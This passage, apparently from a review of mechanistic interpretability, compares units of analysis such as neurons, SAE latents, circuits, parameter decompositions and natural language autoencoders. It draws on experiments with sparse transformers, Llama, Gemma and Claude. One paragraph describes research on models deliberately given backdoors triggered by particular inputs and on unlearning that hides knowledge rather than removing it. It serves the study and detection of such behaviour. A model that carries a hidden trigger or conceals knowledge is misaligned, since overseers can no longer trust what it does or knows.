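A replacement model can also learn to compute its outputs differently from the original. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for all four MLP blocks of a small language model together, so that each one received input containing the errors of the earlier ones. At best, they raised the model's loss by 0.32. When the same transcoders received the original model's error-free activations, the loss rose by 1.6 to 2.2. Faithful transcoders should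 have done better with the cleaner input, so the later ones had probably learned to correct the earlier ones' errors. Ameisen and colleagues train theirs to match the real MLP outputs, which gives less incentive for such correction, but it would still be worth testing any replacement model on the original activations.

### Training a network with few connections

Both of the remaining methods take their nodes from the network's weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most weights at zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. An edge is a nonzero weight, and a node is a neuron or one of the channels through which blocks exchange information.

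They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers each and searched for the smallest circuit that did each task well, replacing all other nodes with their average activation over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Ablating the circuits severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

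The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP block detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its four main components have to the network.

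Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. The complete model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list.

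The researchers used the diagram to predict mistakes on inputs they had not used to find it. This is better evidence for a circuit than a high faithfulness score, because a wrong diagram would probably have predicted different mistakes. However, they chose the three circuits they studied because these looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 nodes in two other layers, with 1,217 connections.

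*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights, and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

The main limitation is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match frontier models. To work around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example worked less well. As with transcoders, the readable circuit is in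 a second model, and researchers still have to show that the original model works the same way.

### Splitting the weights of an existing network

*Parameter decomposition* divides the weights of a trained network into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. This fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but the hope is that it corresponds to a single vector in the space of all the network's parameters. Removing that vector should then change the output only when the network uses the fact.

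The paper requires that the parts add up to the original parameters, that as few as possible be needed for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. The first condition is stricter than circuit faithfulness, since networks with different parameters can behave identically.

In the original method, every part was as large as the whole network, which made it very expensive. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead write each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*:

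W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

When W multiplies an activation vector h, each subcomponent contributes (v · h)u, so it reads along direction v and writes along direction u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

A second network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* g on the current input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 is unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same whichever numbers are drawn, and a penalty keeps g as low as possible.

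This requirement is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither would seem to matter in an ordinary ablation. But removing only one changes the score, so both are important under the stricter requirement.

The 2025 paper tested this method only on toy models, and later work applied it to a single layer of GPT-2 small. The 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, mainly at Goodfire, also searches for the combination of strengths that does the most damage. They applied it to a 67-million-parameter language model. About 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed ended up in use, and about 205 were important at a typical token position. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that this model is one to three orders of magnitude smaller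 than the Gemma 2 models, which have open collections of sparse autoencoders.

The results cast some doubt on using attention heads as the nodes of a circuit. In one layer, a single pair of subcomponents made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution destroyed this attention in all of them. If each node is a whole head, the circuit would represent what may be one mechanism as several nodes.

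### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for a circuit behind one prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that keeps this probability high, first with all the others removed, and then with an adversary that could set the others to any strength.

The simple search found six subcomponents, and the adversarial search found 150. Of the six, four carry the information that the subject is female from "princess" to "lost", and two detect the verb and promote a pronoun.

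| Circuit | "her" with all other parts removed | "her" with the adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Six subcomponents | 0.895 | less than 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit scores higher than the whole model on the usual test because it predicts "her" with more confidence. It even works for "The lady lost her crown". The circuit is more confident because it leaves out all the parts of the model that favour other words, along with the parts that normally suppress them. The adversary can switch on the parts that favour other words without the parts that suppress them, and the prediction of "her" then almost disappears.

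The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce the answer, but the model also uses other parts of the network to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in much of the research that finds circuits by masking out the rest of the network, which would mean that many published circuits are small partly because the test was easy to pass.

The number 150 also depends on the test, in which the adversary took only four steps to find a damaging combination. For the whole decomposition, the distance between the altered and original outputs grew from 0.83 after 20 steps to 40.2 after 320, so resisting an adversary that takes more steps would probably require a larger circuit. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance is the right goal, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many parts that hardly matter in practice. They suggest requiring circuits to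 resist the ablations that researchers are likely to perform, but admit that they have no fully satisfactory answer.

The decomposition does worse on uniqueness than on some of the other criteria. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, so the method does not seem to split parts more finely just because more subcomponents are available. But runs with different random seeds found rather different parts. The average cosine between a subcomponent's vector and its closest match in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way and 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

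### Counting the circuits in a tiny network

In a small enough network, researchers can count all the circuits that can do a task on their own. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that each gave the right answer every time without the rest of the network.

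Each circuit also had many interpretations. Méloux and colleagues assumed that every neuron computes a logic gate and listed the gates that fit its activations. For example, a neuron that computes x1 + x2 has the value 0 if both bits are 0, 1 if only one is 1, and 2 if both are 1. If "true" means more than 0, the neuron computes OR, and if it means more than 1, the neuron computes AND. The rest of the circuit rules out some combinations of gates, but an average of 536 interpretations per circuit remained, or about 45,500 in total.

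Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. Researchers tried two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and, for each, searched for neurons that could act as the intermediate gates. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, with a total of 159 different assignments of gates to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

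These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail, and the circuit search did not test what the excluded neurons were doing. Requiring circuits to be complete, or to withstand an adversary, would eliminate some of the 85. But the 159 placements had already passed the test that causal alignment relies on, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They point out that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

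### The same algorithm in different parts

Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a model's algorithm stayed the same while the components carrying it out changed. These studies favour circuits as units if a circuit is defined as the pattern of roles and not the particular nodes that fill them. A list of attention heads would be out of date after more training, but "find the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one" would still describe what the model does.

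Something similar can happen within one network. For "The prince lost his crown", Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the "princess" circuit. The shared parts include those that detect the verb. The parts that carry "female" forward are missing, and the ones in their place respond to both men and women, though more often to men. When the researchers ran the "princess" sentence with only the six main parts from the "prince" sentence, the model predicted "his". The model may therefore default to "his" unless there is evidence of a female subject. If so, the two sentences involve the same rule but partly different components.

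An algorithm's persistence across networks is weaker evidence if researchers look for the same algorithm each time. When several algorithms fit a single network, as in the XOR experiment, someone who tests only one may find it in every network and conclude that it is universal. The bracket experiment is less open to this objection. Gao and colleagues used a sparse model's circuit to predict a failure on long lists, and dense models with quite different weights failed in the same way. A model that kept an exact count of open brackets would not be expected to fail there, so the result favours the circuit's algorithm over exact counting, even if the sparse and dense models have no nodes in common.

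## Where the approaches disagree, and what direct comparisons show

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of unit on its own. Circuits allow a direct comparison, because researchers can keep the model, prompts and metric the same and change only the kind of node. Other studies compare units on practical tasks, such as detecting a topic in a text or steering a model towards it.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

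*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, compared seven kinds of node in Llama 3.1 8B. Four came directly from the model: MLP activations (the neurons), MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. The other three were latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream.

The task was to choose a singular or plural verb after four kinds of sentence opening, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". For each kind, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to measure its faithfulness and completeness. They let the SAE circuits include the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, which helps the SAEs because those nodes carry whatever the latents leave out.

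Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs to represent "neurons", and that choice explains much of the apparent advantage of SAEs. The outputs come after the matrix W₂, where no nonlinearity singles out the coordinates, so there was little reason to expect them to be sparse. If only one neuron matters for a behavior and its output vector has 4,096 nonzero entries, a circuit of neurons needs one node, while a circuit of output coordinates may need thousands.

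SAEs still had slightly smaller circuits when the researchers ranked nodes with integrated gradients. That gap closed when they switched to RelP, which computes gradients as if the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's activation function were constants. RelP also halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply, as they do in a gated neuron. If the two factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total credit of 12. Halving the gradients gives each factor a credit of 3, so the total matches the product.

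With RelP ranking the nodes, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP helped the SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help those on the residual stream. These approximations affect only which nodes the researchers select, since they tested every circuit in the original model. The neuron circuits were also smaller than the SAE circuits when the researchers had no matched pairs of prompts. Experiments on two Gemma 2 models supported these conclusions.

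A poor ranking puts useless neurons ahead of useful ones, so the circuit must include more neurons before it works. An apparent fact about neurons therefore depended partly on the ranking method.

Two hundred neurons is a small number for a model with 458,752 at every token position, but the connections between neurons are much harder to simplify. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They accept that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their test also replaced everything outside the circuit with averages. In the "princess" example, a six-part circuit did well on that kind of test but failed against an adversary. The comparison between neurons and SAEs is fair because both faced the same test, but a stricter test might require many more than 200 neurons.

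### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The same paper uses different units to repeat a well-known case study from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In the original study, Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The resulting graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another through latents that promote the name of a capital. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" latents with "California" latents, the model answered "Sacramento".

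Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions of this kind. For the Dallas question, they kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens, which left 257 neurons. They then picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched those in the transcoder study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

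To test the groups, they multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the questions.

The match between the groups is weaker evidence than the steering, because the researchers knew which six groups to look for and had 257 neurons to choose from. Some of the labels are also loose. One neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in "say Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The other 234 neurons are not in the diagram. Replacing "Texas" with "California" is also a more demanding test than suppressing "Texas", because it must produce one particular new answer. Making the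 same replacement with neurons would allow a closer comparison.

Still, both studies found that changing an intermediate "Texas" step changes the answer as expected, although they used different models and different units. Together they support the two-step algorithm better than either does alone, but they do not favour neurons over latents.

### Locating a known variable

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, has two parts. One compares methods for finding circuits, and Arora and colleagues report that RelP is the best attribution method on this part. The other compares methods for finding where a network represents a variable from a given causal model, using interchange interventions to test each proposed location.

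Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation for the variable, did best in the second part of the benchmark. SAE latents did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the hidden vectors. The benchmark calls these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used to find such small circuits, so the result doesn't show whether SAE latents are better than MLP neurons.

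We should expect DAS to score best on this benchmark, because it trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores, while an SAE learns its dictionary without information about which variable will be tested. A good score also doesn't rule out a parasite feature. It is more surprising that SAE latents did no better than coordinates that no one had tried to make interpretable.

### Detecting and steering concepts

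*AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares methods for detecting concepts in text and steering Gemma 2 models towards them. A language model gives each steered response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 1 rather than 1.5.

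Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by finetuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive on either task, even though the concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. However, the other methods could learn from examples of each concept, while the SAE was limited to the latent that the description came from. If the description was poor, the latent scored lower because it was tested on a concept it didn't represent.

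A reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), reports that SAEs steer about as well as LoRA, a common finetuning method, when researchers choose and label the latents properly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025) had found a likely reason why the choice matters. Latents that closely track something in the input seldom have a clear effect on the output, and discarding those with weak effects on the output made steering two to three times better. So the poor scores in *AxBench* were partly due to the choice of latents, and good steering requires testing how each latent affects the output.

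Changing neurons can also steer models towards concepts that SAEs found. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) took concepts from SAE latents in Gemma 2 and matched standard steering methods by changing only 64 neurons. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the sets of 256 neurons used to steer towards each of 150 concepts lay mostly in the later layers, with almost none in the first third of the model. Neurons spread over many other layers can therefore produce a concept that an SAE finds at one layer, but successful steering does not show which of those neurons the model normally uses.

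Groups of neurons can also be the unit of analysis. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) factors MLP activations into combinations of neurons. The days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day had some of its own. This looks quite different from the circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found, but the circle is in the residual stream and the groups are in the MLP blocks, so both descriptions could be correct.

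Whether single latents look cleaner than single neurons depends on the measure. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared how differently a unit's activations are distributed for different concepts, and found that SAE latents separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. This measure covers only what activates a unit, so a latent could score well even if nothing later in the network used it.

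In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, neurons matched trained methods at steering but usually not at detection. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on their descriptions, the texts that activate them and the words they promote.

Shone and Dunlap's other experiments use an advantage of neurons that neither *AxBench* nor a circuit score measures. Finetuning changes a model's weights but leaves its neurons in place, so a researcher can compare each neuron before and after. With two separately trained SAEs, a researcher would first have to work out which latents correspond, and many might have no counterpart. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor that a particular input triggers, and found neurons behind the behaviours. They also examined models that others had trained to forget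 hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

These benchmarks help researchers choose a tool, but a method's performance on them is poor evidence of what the network's variables are. For example, prompting did best on the steering test, even though a prompt is not a variable inside the network.

### Found in the network or supplied by a hypothesis

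Users of causal alignment begin with a hypothesis, whereas Cammarata recommends studying the neurons and circuits that are already there and criticises methods that begin with hypothesised features and try to extract them. A researcher who begins with a hypothesis can confirm only what someone has thought of, and may miss quantities that the network uses but people have no word for. Neurons are also easy to search. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can test every neuron in turn, but needs another model or a change to the original one to find a direction that matches no neuron.

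The other side can reply that no method works without assumptions. An SAE assumes that a few latents explain each activation, so it can learn one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square". Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover hidden variables from observations alone without extra structure. Their example of using such structure is the sparse shift autoencoder, which trains on pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under stated assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale.

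SAEs rely on a hypothesis about the form of the variables, while causal alignments rely on one about their meaning. A hypothesis about meaning is easier to refute because it predicts a particular output after each intervention, but a hypothesis about form is better for finding candidate variables. Researchers can also use the two methods in sequence, as in the study of how language models compare quantities.

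### One correct list or several

The case for a canonical list of variables is that the choice of variables affects predictions. For example, a researcher who picks the wrong one of the two XNOR circuits will make wrong predictions about interventions. Peng and colleagues also found that most latents from a smaller SAE persisted in larger ones, which would be odd if the choice of latents were arbitrary.

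However, Leask and colleagues found that larger SAEs split the latents of smaller ones and add new ones, and Méloux and colleagues found 85 working circuits in a network with six hidden neurons. People also need different amounts of detail. Someone checking whether a model can identify Einstein can use a single Einstein latent, while someone studying why it calls Einstein German may need to break that latent into parts.

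Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has recently moved away from its main aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so safety researchers need ways to inspect activations soon. This change in priorities doesn't rule out a canonical list of components, since one could exist and still take too long to find.

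Some of the disagreements are only differences in level of detail. Two lists of variables can both be right if merging variables in one gives the other, as when researchers group several latents under "Texas". They conflict if neither can be merged into the other and they predict different results for the same intervention. Many of the disagreements between small and large SAEs may be only differences in detail, but the A-only and B-only explanations of the two-copy network did conflict.

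### What activates a unit and what it does

Most descriptions of neurons and latents are based on the texts that activate them most. This is useful because anyone can check such a description on new text. Such a description is also enough for a monitor that only has to recognise harmful requests.

A unit's description can be a poor guide to its effects. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic steered a model with latents related to social bias. Raising one that was active in discussions of gender bias increased the model's gender bias, as expected. But some latents that seemed to concern gender also had a large effect on age bias, and a latent for neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) similarly distinguishes, in its subtitle, a label that names an "activation regime" from one that names a "causal axis".

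A unit's outgoing connections may be a better guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026 that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer that behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also favour outgoing connections, citing their "John" neuron.

Neither an accurate description nor an effect is enough by itself. In the recoded XNOR circuit, D1 had an accurate description but no effect. The random directions in BERT had effects without a description. Parasite features have both and are still false variables. Tigges and colleagues come closest to testing the whole path from what drives a neuron to what uses its output, because their modes depend on both ends.

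### Whether a replacement describes the network

SAEs and transcoders add another dispute because researchers who use them study a second network. In a 2024 forum post, Bushnaq argued that many people underestimated how much inserting an SAE into a model worsens its predictions. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into the residual stream usually made the predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying a circuit of latents means inserting several SAEs at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

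The usual scores understate how much an SAE degrades a model's performance. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 10. Replacing the activation with the output of an SAE that "recovers 98%" of the loss gives a loss of 3.14. For a good model, even a small reduction in loss can take a great deal of extra training. The researcher Leo Gao agreed in a reply that comparisons with a zeroed activation give misleadingly large percentages. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, found the argument plausible but noted that converting loss into computation is difficult. He still expected SAEs to be useful.

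Defenders of replacement models can point out that every explanation simplifies. If a direction from an SAE has the predicted effect in the original model, the finding is about the original model, even if the SAE reconstructs other things badly. The Texas-to-California swap is evidence of this kind. It does not show that the graph is complete, because the graph omits whatever the replacement model missed.

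Neurons avoid reconstruction error, which Arora and colleagues count as a major advantage. But explanations also rely on descriptions of the units, and the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues showed that these are approximate too. All the error in a neuron-based explanation comes from the descriptions, where it is easier to overlook than reconstruction error, which accounts for much of the error with SAEs and can be measured directly.

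### The five units against the criteria

The entries in this table come from different networks and tasks, so they do not add up to a ranking.

| Unit | Causal use and role | Completeness | Uniqueness | Atomicity | Prediction on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | About 200 control verb agreement in Llama | Exact for MLP blocks, but attention heads have none | The activation function fixes the coordinates | Most have one main mode, but some have several | Descriptions work best for strong activations |
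| Directions | Moving a weekday around its circle changes the answer | Each covers one concept | Depends on the examples and coordinates | Weekdays need a plane | Gemma's "factual" direction reversed during a conversation |
| SAE latents | Editing them changes facts, but a partly random SAE did as well | Error was still falling at 98,304 latents in GPT-2 | Two seeds shared 42% of latents in Pythia | "Einstein" splits into several parts | Some well-described latents miss most similar texts |
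| Causal alignments | Swaps worked for a price boundary in Alpaca, but parasites pass too | Cover only the hypothesised variables | 159 placements passed in a tiny network | BERT's entailment variable split into two words | Alpaca's boundary carried over to new prices |
| Circuits | Ablating them badly damaged weight-sparse models | Six parts predicted "her", but 150 were needed against an adversary | 85 worked in a tiny network | Depends on the nodes, and one mechanism can span several heads | A bracket circuit predicted errors on long lists |

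The neurons' advantage in uniqueness comes from the architecture and would hold even in a network with random parameters, so it does not show whether each neuron has a meaning. The criterion in the last column is harder to meet without learning something about the trained network. The bracket circuit provides the strongest evidence on that criterion.

### Descriptions without a fixed list

Every approach in the table assumes that an explanation needs a list of parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to do without one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, then turns that text back into an activation. Text can express ideas that nobody listed beforehand, whereas an SAE can only combine entries from its dictionary.

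The autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activation in place of a word's vector in its prompt and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description and has to produce the original activation. The loss is the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

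This loss does not require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle learn a code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both on summaries of texts written by another model, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. After the first stage, the models explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raised this to 60–80%.

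One experiment used the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then reconstructed an activation from each version. They scaled the difference between the two activations and added it to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a different word, most often "mouse" or "house".

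This is evidence that the plan in the description affects what the model writes. The researchers still added a direction, but they made it for this one use instead of finding it in a dictionary. That makes uniqueness and atomicity hard to apply, because two differently worded descriptions might lead to the same activation, and a sentence has no obvious division into variables.

The descriptions also contain false details. The verbaliser might, for a text about a historical dynasty, name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

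The objection to flexible probes is stronger here because the verbaliser is an entire language model. It can infer a user's occupation from clues in the activation, even if the original model never put those clues together. A reader can't tell from the description which model made the inference. An intervention like the one with the rabbit can provide evidence, but researchers would need to run one for each claim that matters.

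A description can be useful for auditing if it leads to something people can check by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language.
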